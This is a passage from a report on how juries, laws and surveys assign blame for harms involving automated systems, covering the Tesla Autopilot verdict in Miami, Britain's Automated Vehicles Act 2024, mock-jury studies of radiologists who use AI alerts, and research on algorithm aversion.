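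Arnestad's Norwegian study included people who owned cars with some capacity for autonomous driving, and Dinerstein reports the same manual mode effect among them. This makes it less likely that the effect comes merely from unfamiliarity. But these owners chose to buy such cars, so they may have already differed from other people, and they had not necessarily experienced a sudden failure. They were also only a subset of 136 participants, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

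Experience may also affect people's judgments indirectly, by changing what they think the cars can do. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues at Cardiff University found in simulated crashes that the perceived capability of an autonomous car determined how people judged blame and trust. If so, people who have watched driverless taxis handle busy streets for years might judge a crash differently from people who know the taxis only from news reports, even if both groups apply the same standard.

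The samples also limit how far these results apply elsewhere. Awad's participants were American, Franklin's were British and many of Arnestad's were Norwegian. The Chinese and Korean results suggest that people outside the West also blame occupants who are not in control. But that study compared the occupants with taxi passengers, not with the car, so it doesn't test Awad's finding that the car gets less blame than the driver when both err.

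The stories also tend to put the person and the machine in the same car. Meier, Wylie and Laham note in *Who's to Blame?* that earlier research has mostly covered agents acting alone or people supervising machines, and that less is known about cases where a person and a machine act independently. A collision between a driverless taxi and an ordinary driver is one such case. Neither has a duty to supervise the other, so the tendency to blame the supervisor does little to predict whom people will blame.

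## The Tesla Autopilot verdict and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami decided a case much like the stories in those experiments. A driver had switched on his Tesla's Autopilot, looked away from the road and killed a pedestrian, and the jurors had to assign him and Tesla each a percentage of the fault. Juries divide fault case by case after a crash, whereas Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out in advance when a company is responsible for a car's driving and when the person in the driving seat is.

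### The crash in Key Largo

Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom set out the facts in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). On 25 April 2019, George McGee was in a Tesla Model S a few miles from his home in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot steering and controlling the speed. Autopilot's cruise control did not exceed 45 mph on ordinary roads, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it.

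The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign. The car's sensors detected the sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but the car sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot switched itself off about 1.65 seconds before the impact, or about 150 feet at 62 mph, and gave only a visual alert. The Tesla hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

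McGee told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking". He later admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds before reaching it at his speed. He also admitted that he knew the car was not self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job. But according to the plaintiffs, he also believed that the car would stop for a parked vehicle. A driver can accept that he is responsible for a car and still expect it to protect him when he makes a mistake.

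In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had locked the driver out 23 times for inattention. After a lockout, he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On the day of the crash, it had already locked him out once, and he was one warning chime away from a second lockout. Tesla had recorded this behaviour but hadn't given him extra training or significantly restricted his use of the system.

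### The case against Tesla

McGee settled with the victims before the trial, so Tesla was the only defendant. The plaintiffs argued that its car lacked three safeguards, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists in order to criticise them:

- *Geofencing*, which would have prevented McGee from using Autopilot on that road. The owner's manual said that automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere.
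- *Camera-based monitoring*, which would have checked that he was watching the road. Tesla's system relied on detecting his hands on the wheel.
- *Automatic braking for hazards outside the lane*, such as the parked Tahoe.

They also argued that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly. Drivers had to find the warnings in an electronic manual on the car's touchscreen. Bloom accepted that these warnings appeared clear, but part of the claim was that they were "inadequate due to their inaccessibility", as Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Autopilot Suit Over Fatal Florida Crash Goes to Trial* (2025) quotes her.

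The plaintiffs also used Autopilot's name and marketing in their case. In closing, their lead lawyer said that even using the word "Autopilot" showed that Tesla was willing to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. A Tesla commercial had claimed that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". In 2016 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had said that the car's radar would trigger the brakes for anything large or dense, even "an alien spaceship".

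McGee's belief about parked cars resembles Musk's claim, but there is no evidence that he heard the claim or saw the commercial. He had probably watched videos on Tesla's website or elsewhere, one of which showed people driving with their hands off the wheel. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, Bloom had dismissed the negligent misrepresentation claim before the trial, so the jury found Tesla liable for the car's design or warnings, not for misrepresenting it. The marketing may still have influenced how jurors judged the design and warnings.

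### Tesla's defence

Tesla (2025) blamed McGee alone. It said he was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. It added that it had met industry standards and repeatedly told drivers to pay attention. It also warned that if it had to pay whenever a reckless driver misused a safety feature, manufacturers would stop offering such features.

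Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and an expert for the plaintiffs, thought that confusion and complacency about Autopilot had caused the crash, but she conceded that she had no empirical data showing that the name confused people. She and the plaintiffs' other expert, Alan Moore, accepted that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot. Moore also acknowledged that people driving without Autopilot run the same stop sign.

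Tesla had successfully blamed the driver before. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the company won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. But Benavides Leon and Angulo had not bought the car or agreed to supervise it. Like the walker in the mare's case, they had no control over the risk, so a jury could not reject their claim by saying they had brought the harm on themselves.

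### From 33% of the fault to $243 million

The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Florida law required Tesla to pay only its share of the compensation. *Benavides v. Tesla*, a CarComplaints news report, gives the reduced awards, and Tesla's motion gives the full amounts.

| Millions of dollars | Benavides Leon's estate | Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compensation | 59.00 | 70.00 | 129.00 |
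| McGee's share (67%) | 39.53 | 46.90 | 86.43 |
| Tesla's share (33%) | 19.47 | 23.10 | 42.57 |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | | | 200.00 |
| Total Tesla owes | | | 242.57 |

The jury assigned McGee a share of the fault, but his settlement determined what he paid. Punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, make up 82% of what Tesla owes. If the jury had found Tesla only 10% responsible but awarded the same punitive damages, the company would still have owed about $213 million.

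The 33% of the fault that the jury assigned to Tesla lies between the experimental results. Awad's representative sample blamed the car and the driver almost equally, while Avery's participants gave the AI system only 12 or 13 points out of 100. The verdict shows that jurors can assign most of the fault to an operator and still punish the company severely. A single verdict can't show which experiment better predicts jury decisions, especially since McGee's conduct was worse than that of most drivers in the experiments' stories.

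Tesla argues that the plaintiffs inflamed the jury with evidence about Musk, other crashes and missing data. Tesla is in effect accusing the jury of what Alicke calls blame validation. As support, it notes that the jury awarded $129 million in compensation, $20 million more than the plaintiffs requested. But angry jurors could also have assigned Tesla more than a third of the fault, so any anger affected the damages more than the division of fault.

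Cummings told a Bloomberg podcast that she thought the jurors had awarded punitive damages because Tesla covered up data from the crash, which a forensic specialist later recovered. She was a witness for the plaintiffs and did not sit on the jury, so this is only her impression. Tesla replies that Bloom had already rejected the claim that it withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith. If Cummings is right, most of the $243 million was punishment for what Tesla did after the crash, and other carmakers can learn less from the verdict about how to design their systems.

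### The appeal

Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over autopilot crash* (2026). Within weeks of the verdict, it settled another Autopilot case, over a 2019 crash in California that killed 15-year-old Jovani Maldonado, but it continued to fight this one. In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the jury's decision (Bolado, *Tesla Can't Escape $243M Autopilot Crash Verdict*, 2026).

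Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Alabama and Georgia. The attorneys general of all three states support the appeal (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). In September the victims replied that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that Autopilot's marketing misled McGee and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

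The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the finding of fault. Florida allows them only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which the plaintiffs must prove by clear and convincing evidence. *Tesla To Face Punitive Damages Claim At Trial Over Fla. Crash* (Bolado, 2025) reports that Bloom let the jury consider them because there was evidence that Tesla knew of dangers in the system. But the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group that supports Tesla, relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision by a Florida appeals court. That court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case, partly because the system was state of the art and met industry standards.

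Even if the Eleventh Circuit allows punitive damages, it could reduce them. Florida generally caps them at three times the compensation. Tesla wants the court to triple only its $42.57 million share of the compensation, which would cap punitive damages at about $128 million and reduce its total bill to $170 million. Tripling the full $129 million in compensation would set the cap at $387 million, well above the punitive award. Tesla also argues that the Constitution limits punitive damages here to the amount of compensation it owes, which would reduce its total bill to about $85 million.

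Florida's Senate Bill 1616 would have limited manufacturers' liability for driver-assistance systems in future cases, but it died in committee in March 2026, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese summary of Electrek's reporting.

### Do names make drivers trust a car too much?

There is some data on whether the name "Autopilot" confuses drivers, though Cummings lacked it. In *What's in a name?* (2020), Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, reports a survey of more than 2,000 drivers, who were given the names of driver-assistance systems but not their makers. About 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with 33% or fewer for each other name. All the systems required the driver's attention.

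To find out whether drivers trust its system too much, a company has to ask what they think it will do in particular situations. Tesla asked 675 drivers in Germany about Autopilot, and only 47 of them (7%) thought the car could drive itself. McGee would not have been among those 47, because he knew that his car wasn't self-driving, but he wrongly expected it to stop for a parked vehicle.

Names aren't the only cause of overtrust. In a later survey by the same institute, about 53% of regular users of General Motors' Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 42% for Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. "Super Cruise" doesn't sound more autonomous than "Autopilot", but the system lets people drive without their hands on the wheel. Daily experience of a car that steers itself may therefore matter more than its name. But the owners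 chose their cars, so people who like to hand over control may have bought the systems that allow it.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, called the name "Autopilot" misleading because it suggests that the driver isn't in control, and noted that other companies tend to use words like "assist". It also found that the system's checks on driver attention were too weak for how much of the driving it took over. Tesla recalled its cars to strengthen the checks, but kept the name and did not restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for. NHTSA later opened a new investigation into whether the recall was adequate.

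In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" was misleading. It threatened a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state, then dropped the threat in February 2026 after the company stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing there. A new name may help future buyers, but it will probably not change the habits of people like McGee, who have already learned to rely on the system.

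### What Britain's Act changes

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates cars that help a driver from cars that drive themselves. To count as self-driving, a car must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road in order to intervene. The government can then authorise it, and a company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, becomes its "authorised self-driving entity", responsible for how the car drives.

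The person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, this person cannot be prosecuted for how it drives, for instance if it speeds or runs a red light. The user-in-charge must still be fit and licensed to drive, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If the car can travel without a user-in-charge, as a driverless taxi does, a licensed operator oversees it.

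The user-in-charge also has to take over when the car asks. The car must make the request noticeable, give the person enough time to respond, and keep driving safely in the meantime. A person who hasn't taken over when that time runs out loses their immunity, but the car must still be able to handle the situation safely, for example by stopping. Beckers's participants blamed Robyn for not taking over immediately, but under these rules Britain should refuse to authorise a car like Robyn's as self-driving.

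The Act's safety principles must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. It also differs from Florida's test for a defective product, which takes account of the technology available when the manufacturer made the car. Tesla could argue in Miami that no car in 2019 would have stopped, but in Britain that would be a reason not to authorise any of those cars.

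Under the Act, a company whose car drives badly faces fines, orders to correct the problem, and suspension or loss of its authorisation. The company commits a crime if it withholds safety information from the government or provides safety information that is false or misleading, and its managers may be guilty too. The Act also creates inspectors who investigate accidents without assigning blame, much as the NTSB does, and bans marketing a car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself.

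Victims get compensation mainly through an older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If a self-driving car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victims and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Victims don't have to prove that the software was defective, a task that took four years and several experts in the Miami case.

Almost none of this affects drivers yet. Under the timetable the government announced in June 2025, companies could pilot driverless taxis and bus-like services from spring 2026, but the full scheme won't begin until the second half of 2027. Until then, the person in the driving seat of a private car in Britain has no such immunity.

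Other jurisdictions divide responsibility differently. Since 2017, Germany has let drivers turn their attention away from the road while a highly automated system is driving, but they must take over when the system prompts them or when it is obvious that they should. The second condition makes it easier to blame them afterwards. California police have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer since July 2026 when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, because there is no driver to ticket.

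### The same crash in Britain

If McGee had crashed the same car in Britain, the new Act would not have protected him. Autopilot needed constant supervision, so the car would have failed the self-driving test. The Act could have protected him if the full scheme had been in force and he had been in an authorised car and had not pressed the accelerator.

| | Florida, 2019 car | Britain, 2019 car | Britain, authorised self-driving car |
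|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for the driving? | McGee | McGee | The authorised company |
| Who compensates the victims? | McGee, by settlement, and Tesla for its 33% | McGee's insurer; Tesla too if they prove a defect | The car's insurer, which may recover from the manufacturer |
| Could McGee be guilty of a driving offence? | Yes | Yes | Not unless he ignored a request to take over |
| How might the company be punished? | Punitive damages | Prosecution for misleading marketing, once that offence is in force | Fines or loss of authorisation |

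In a car authorised under the Automated Vehicles Act, McGee could legally have looked away from the road. The regulator would ask whether a careful and competent driver would have stopped at the sign, and one obviously would have. If the car had asked him to take over in good time and he had kept looking for his phone, he would have lost his immunity. But the company would also have to explain why the car drove on through the junction.

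McGee's foot on the accelerator makes the case harder. The immunity covers only someone who isn't controlling the car, so if pressing the pedal switched off the self-driving system, he would become the driver at that moment. The Miami jury could treat the pedal press as one of several reasons to give him most of the fault, whereas under the British rules, whether he committed any crime at all could depend on it.

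The British victims would probably be paid sooner but receive far less. In England and Wales, for instance, the parents of a 22-year-old cannot claim bereavement damages, and courts rarely award punitive damages. These differences have nothing to do with automation, so the size of the Miami verdict isn't evidence that carmakers fare worse before juries than they will under the British Act.

### Would immunity make drivers careless?

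One objection to the Act is that people who can't be prosecuted will stop paying attention. In an authorised car this is largely intended, because the system must be safe without their attention. McGee had full legal responsibility and risked his own life, but he ignored the warnings often enough for Autopilot to lock him out 23 times. Vasquez, the safety driver in Tempe, had been in a similar position. Two crashes can't show how many other people stay alert because they fear prosecution, but they suggest that the threat of punishment is not enough to keep people watching a car that seldom needs help.

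The more serious danger is confusion between the two kinds of car. Someone might get used to reading in an authorised car on the motorway, then do the same in a borrowed car that only assists the driver. A single car may have both kinds of system, leaving its owner immune on one road and fully responsible after turning onto another. The ban on confusing marketing should help with the first problem, but solving the second depends on a clear display of which system is on.

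People may also be slow to take over after half an hour of reading, even when they want to. The Act deals with this by requiring the car to cope if they don't take over. How well this protects people depends on the government's testing, because a car that stops safely on an empty test track may do something more dangerous in fast traffic.

### Do juries deter useful technology?

Business groups argue that the Miami verdict punishes Tesla for offering a safety feature that most people use properly. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce calls such liability an "innovation tax", and a manufacturers' association makes a similar complaint (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers, which like the business groups has a financial interest in the question, replies that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026,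 *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

The business groups are right that a jury sees the harm a system causes but not the harm it prevents. The jurors in Miami heard from Angulo, but nobody can identify a driver whom Autopilot saved from a crash and call him as a witness. But buyers already pay manufacturers to protect the people inside the car. They have less reason to pay for the safety of a couple standing at the roadside, so without liability a manufacturer has less reason to provide it.

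The objection that the jury relied on hindsight is strongest for automatic braking outside the lane. The Chamber points out that such a system might brake for hazards that aren't there, and the car behind might then hit the Tesla. Tesla had to weigh those collisions against the ones the system would prevent, and a jury that knows the car hit the Tahoe may give too little weight to collisions from false braking.

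That argument is much weaker for geofencing. The car's cruise control already limited its speed to 45 mph away from highways, so the software could evidently detect that McGee was on the wrong kind of road. After investigating a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the NTSB had recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and monitor drivers better. Tesla didn't respond, and it maintains that NHTSA later rejected the recommendations. Tesla also had a record of McGee's 23 lockouts. Cummings thought the later recall would probably have suspended his access to Autopilot on the day of the crash, which suggests Tesla could have dealt with drivers like him without giving up the feature.

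A statute gives companies more notice of what they have to do, but it doesn't stop them from being judged in hindsight. "Careful and competent" is a general standard, and the British regulator will often have to decide after a crash whether a car met it at a particular junction, by which time everyone knows what the car should have done.

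## Radiologists, AI readings and mock juries

McGee's Tesla sounded no alarm before it hit the parked Tahoe. Diagnostic software often does raise an alarm, and a doctor then has to decide whether to believe it. One such system searches chest scans for blood clots in the lungs. If it detects one, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue, displays an orange alert and highlights the suspicious area. Otherwise the scan keeps its place. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied a hospital system that introduced this software. Its radiologists agreed with 84% of the alarms and 97% of the all-clears.

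The radiologist makes the final diagnosis whatever the software shows. She can overrule a correct alarm, or miss a clot that the software missed too. She can also accept a false alarm, or diagnose a clot that isn't there.

### A missed bleed and a missed cancer

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how jurors judge radiologists who miss a finding, in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Of their 1,334 American participants, 652 read about a radiologist who missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and 682 read about one who missed lung cancer. In both stories, the patient or the family sued. Participants answered one question: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" (quoted in Xi and Shroff, 2025, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*). The researchers counted "no" as siding with the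 plaintiff.

Each participant read one of five versions, chosen at random. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the plaintiff in each:

| Version | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned that 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
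| AI caught it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI caught it, and jurors learned that 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In every version of each case, the radiologist missed the abnormality. When the AI had caught it, the share of mock jurors siding with the plaintiff was about 17 points higher than without AI in the bleed case and 13 or 14 points higher in the cancer case. When the AI had missed it too, the share was not significantly lower than without AI. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein calls the extra liability for contradicting a correct AI system an "AI penalty".

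Some of this penalty is reasonable, because an alarm that highlights the bleed makes the harm easier to prevent. But the alarm may also make jurors overestimate how easily the harm could have been prevented. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin as saying that once someone points out an abnormality, jurors can see it themselves and find it hard to excuse an expert for missing it.

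### Why the error rates mattered

The false discovery rate is the percentage of alarms that are false, and the false omission rate is the percentage of all-clears that are wrong. In the experiment's brain-bleed story, disclosing a 50% false discovery rate lowered the plaintiff's share by 24 points, enough to remove the penalty. Disclosing a 1% false omission rate lowered it by 16 points when the AI had also missed the bleed.

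In the cancer story the reductions were only 6 and 7 points, which could easily be due to chance with about 136 people per version. The evidence that error rates protect radiologists therefore comes mostly from the brain-bleed story.

Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI "gets everything perfect", so learning that it makes mistakes makes them more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it. This explains the effect of the 50% figure well, since ignoring an alarm that is wrong half the time isn't obviously careless, but it explains the effect of the 1% figure poorly, because that figure makes the software look nearly perfect. Jurors may instead have reasoned that a bleed missed by such a reliable system must have been hard to see.

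The researchers also suggest that mentioning one reader's imperfection makes jurors more forgiving of the other's. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could tell jurors that the software often misses bleeds. Jurors should still be lenient if the reminder of imperfection explains their leniency, but not if they are judging how hard the bleed was to see.

A 50% false discovery rate sounds worse than it is. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which lung-clot software detected 88% of clots and correctly cleared 86% of scans without one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a clot:

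- The software flags 88 of them, plus 126 of the 900 healthy patients, so 59% of its alarms are false.
- It clears 786 scans, 12 of which show a clot, so 1.5% of its all-clears are wrong.

The rates in the experiment are therefore realistic for quite a good system. But in a real trial the patient's lawyer could say that the same system catches 88% of clots, and jurors who heard both figures might be less lenient.

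### Reading the scan before seeing the alarm

Bernstein's team then tested whether the order of work matters. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read a brain-bleed case in which the AI correctly flagged the scan and the radiologist overruled it. The patient received t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but can make bleeding worse, and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI result already available. In the other, she read it once without the AI and then again with it.

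After the single reading, 74.7% of jurors sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% after the double reading, which is close to the 56.3% without AI in the earlier experiment. The radiologist rejected the AI finding in both versions, so AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* can't be right to suggest that jurors penalised doctors who seemed to rubber-stamp it. More likely, jurors took the first of the two readings as a sign of care, or as evidence that the radiologist would have missed the bleed without the software too.

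The double reading may therefore protect the radiologist without helping the patient, who suffered the same injury either way. A second reading also takes time. It is unknown whether double reading reduces liability when the AI misses the abnormality (AJMC, 2026).

### Accepting or rejecting advice on treatment

An earlier experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), asked Americans about a doctor treating ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a dose five times as high. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision, so a higher rating means less liability.

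Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with Americans, Germans and German physicians. They included physicians because German courts have no lay jury to decide negligence and rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

| Doctor's decision | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
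|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| High dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The 2026 paper prints the physicians' 6.07 as "60.07", evidently by mistake.)

The American results from 2020 suggest that doctors do not increase their liability by following unusual AI advice. Legal scholars had warned that they would, because malpractice law favours standard care. For either dose, the AI's support raised the rating by 1.2 points, while giving the standard dose instead of the high one raised it by only 0.7. A doctor who gave five times the usual dose on the AI's advice was rated slightly higher than one who ignored the advice and gave the usual dose.

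The American pattern held up, as Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise, but in 2023 the AI's support made a difference of only 0.4 points, a third of what it had been. Attitudes to AI may have changed, or the two samples may have differed. The German physicians were more lenient towards the doctor overall, and they rated accepting the AI's advice as equally reasonable whichever dose it recommended.

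In both lines of research, people judge a doctor more harshly for rejecting advice that turns out to be right. The results seem to conflict on whether following wrong advice protects the doctor. Tobia's best-rated doctors had all followed bad advice, whereas Bernstein's radiologists gained no significant protection when the AI had made the same mistake. But Tobia and colleagues had no version without AI, so they could not tell whether participants were rewarding doctors for following the advice or punishing them for rejecting it. Bernstein's results make punishment the more likely explanation, at least for missed findings. The tasks also differ, because nobody knows how a dose will turn out when the doctor chooses it, while a bleed is already visible on the scan.

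### What a cautious doctor will do

Neither of Bernstein's experiments included a radiologist who accepts a false alarm. That mistake often does less harm than missing a bleed, and the patient may never discover it. Suppose that missing a real bleed is ten times as bad for a patient as acting on a false alarm. If *p* is the chance that the alarm is right, the expected harm is 10*p* from overruling it and 1 − *p* from accepting it. These are equal when *p* is 1/11, so a radiologist who considers only the patient should overrule alarms with less than about a 9% chance of being right.

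Suppose she considers only her legal risk, and that this risk has the same ten-to-one ratio without AI. In the brain-bleed story, a correct alarm made a verdict for the plaintiff about 1.3 times as likely. That raises the ratio to 13 to one, so she overrules only alarms with less than about a 7% chance of being right. Some patients whose alarms have a 7% to 9% chance of being right will get treatment that does them more harm than good on average.

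This change is modest, but it grows if the alarm also makes patients more likely to sue. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions keep AI findings permanently with the images, where a patient's lawyer could presumably find them. If this doubled the number of lawsuits over missed bleeds, the radiologist's threshold would fall to about 4%. Telling jurors that half the alarms are false would raise it again. But telling them that all-clears are almost always right would give her less reason to look closely at a scan the software has cleared.

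A doctor who accepts a false alarm about a lung clot may prescribe unnecessary blood thinners, which can cause bleeding. A stroke patient wrongly flagged as bleeding may go without a drug that would have dissolved the clot. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that radiologists who rely on AI may gradually get worse at reading scans without it, which would make it harder for them to recognise false alarms.

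This incentive is limited because a doctor who prevents harm is unlikely to be sued. In Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, Stremitzer therefore advises doctors to reject AI advice they strongly believe is wrong. Liability also affects the software's developers. In the economic model of *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026), doctors may use AI too little when liability is moderate. They may use it too much when liability is high, because the AI company then has more reason to improve the software's accuracy.

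In the hospitals that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, radiologists rejected 30% of the clot alarms in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the alarms were usually right, or stopped checking them carefully. The study did not examine fear of lawsuits. After years of use, some radiologists still rejected half the alarms while others accepted nearly all, so any legal pressure to defer did not affect everyone equally. Patients' death rates stayed roughly the same, but that measure is too crude to detect much unnecessary treatment.

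### Whether doctors can know when to trust the software

Christopher Myers, a professor at Johns Hopkins Carey Business School, argues in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) that AI can put an "almost superhuman" burden on physicians. In Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors*, Shefali Patil similarly complains that physicians must "flawlessly interpret technology even its creators can't fully explain". All ten physicians in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) worried about relying on AI uncritically, which could count as negligence. Some feared that even recording whether they had accepted its advice could affect their liability.

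The reply is that judging advice is part of a doctor's job. A physician quoted in *It's still 100% on me* (2026) compared AI advice to a colleague's opinion. The physician had testified in a case where a doctor was liable for a patient's injury after consulting another provider and departing from professional guidelines. The physician thought that following an AI system's advice against the guidelines carries the same legal risk.

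The comparison works well for treatment, where guidelines give the doctor an independent check, but less well for scans, because no guideline can tell a radiologist whether a particular grey patch is a bleed. She can ask a colleague what he saw there, while the software may only highlight an area. But a hospital can measure the software's error rate on thousands of scans, which it can seldom do for a colleague.

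Even with that information, some doctors may misjudge the software. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarises an essay in the medical journal *JAMA* that says a doctor's supervision may sometimes make the result less accurate. The professional duty is therefore easiest to defend when the hospital tells doctors how often the software errs on patients like theirs and gives them time to check. If it does neither, it asks them to take responsibility for a judgment they have little basis for.

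### Whom patients blame

In most surveys, respondents hold the doctor responsible more often than any other party. In *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, a Romanian survey that let people name several parties, 77.4% held the clinician responsible for a wrong AI-assisted diagnosis, 49.5% the developer and 28.3% the healthcare institution. According to *From Assistance to Autonomy*, the public mostly holds physicians responsible, while physicians more often name developers and institutions. In a European Society of Radiology survey that *Radiologist burnout* cites, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

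Patients may name the doctor partly because they want someone who can answer for a mistake. A patient in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* insisted, "There has to be a physician behind it". The physicians in that study accepted this but pointed out that they don't control how the software works. This puts them partly in Elish's moral crumple zone, though they make the final diagnosis. The Norwegians in *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* wanted doctors to take the AI's assessment seriously but also use their own judgment, so a doctor can't satisfy them by always following the software or by ignoring it.

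### Why real lawsuits may turn out differently

Tacconelli and colleagues say there are still too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to check the mock juries against. More will probably come. Berlin found that in Cook County, Illinois, the first ultrasound lawsuit came more than ten years after the technology was introduced, the first CT lawsuit after eight years and the first MRI lawsuit after four. Diagnostic errors were also involved in 71.3% of radiology malpractice claims, compared with 27.6% in other specialties, according to AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs*.

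Bernstein's participants judged only the radiologist, but a real jury may also have to consider the hospital and the developer. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 American mock jurors divided fault for harms from generative AI, including one caused by a weight-loss plan. About a third gave some of the fault to the AI system itself. When the researchers told them the system could not legally bear any, they often moved that share to the victim or the user. If jurors in a hospital case did the same, the radiologist could end up with blame they had first assigned to the software.

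## Trust in algorithms and robots after a visible mistake

Experiments seem to conflict on whether people still trust an algorithm or robot after seeing it make a mistake. People who saw a forecasting algorithm make errors tended to avoid it afterwards, even when it was more accurate than they were. But people in a simulated fire followed a robot that had got lost a few minutes earlier.

### Watching a forecast go wrong

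*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants in total. In three of them, people played a university admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. In the other two, they ranked American states by the number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data.

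Four of the studies varied whether people saw the accuracy of the model's predictions, a person's predictions, both, or neither during a practice round. Participants then chose whether the model or the person would make the predictions that determined their bonus. The person was usually the participant, but in one study it was somebody else.

In all four studies, participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Seeing the person's results did not significantly reduce the number who chose the person, even though human predictions were less accurate. Their average error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's in predictions about students and 90% to 97% larger in predictions about airline passengers. Of the participants who saw both sets of results, 83% saw the model do better.

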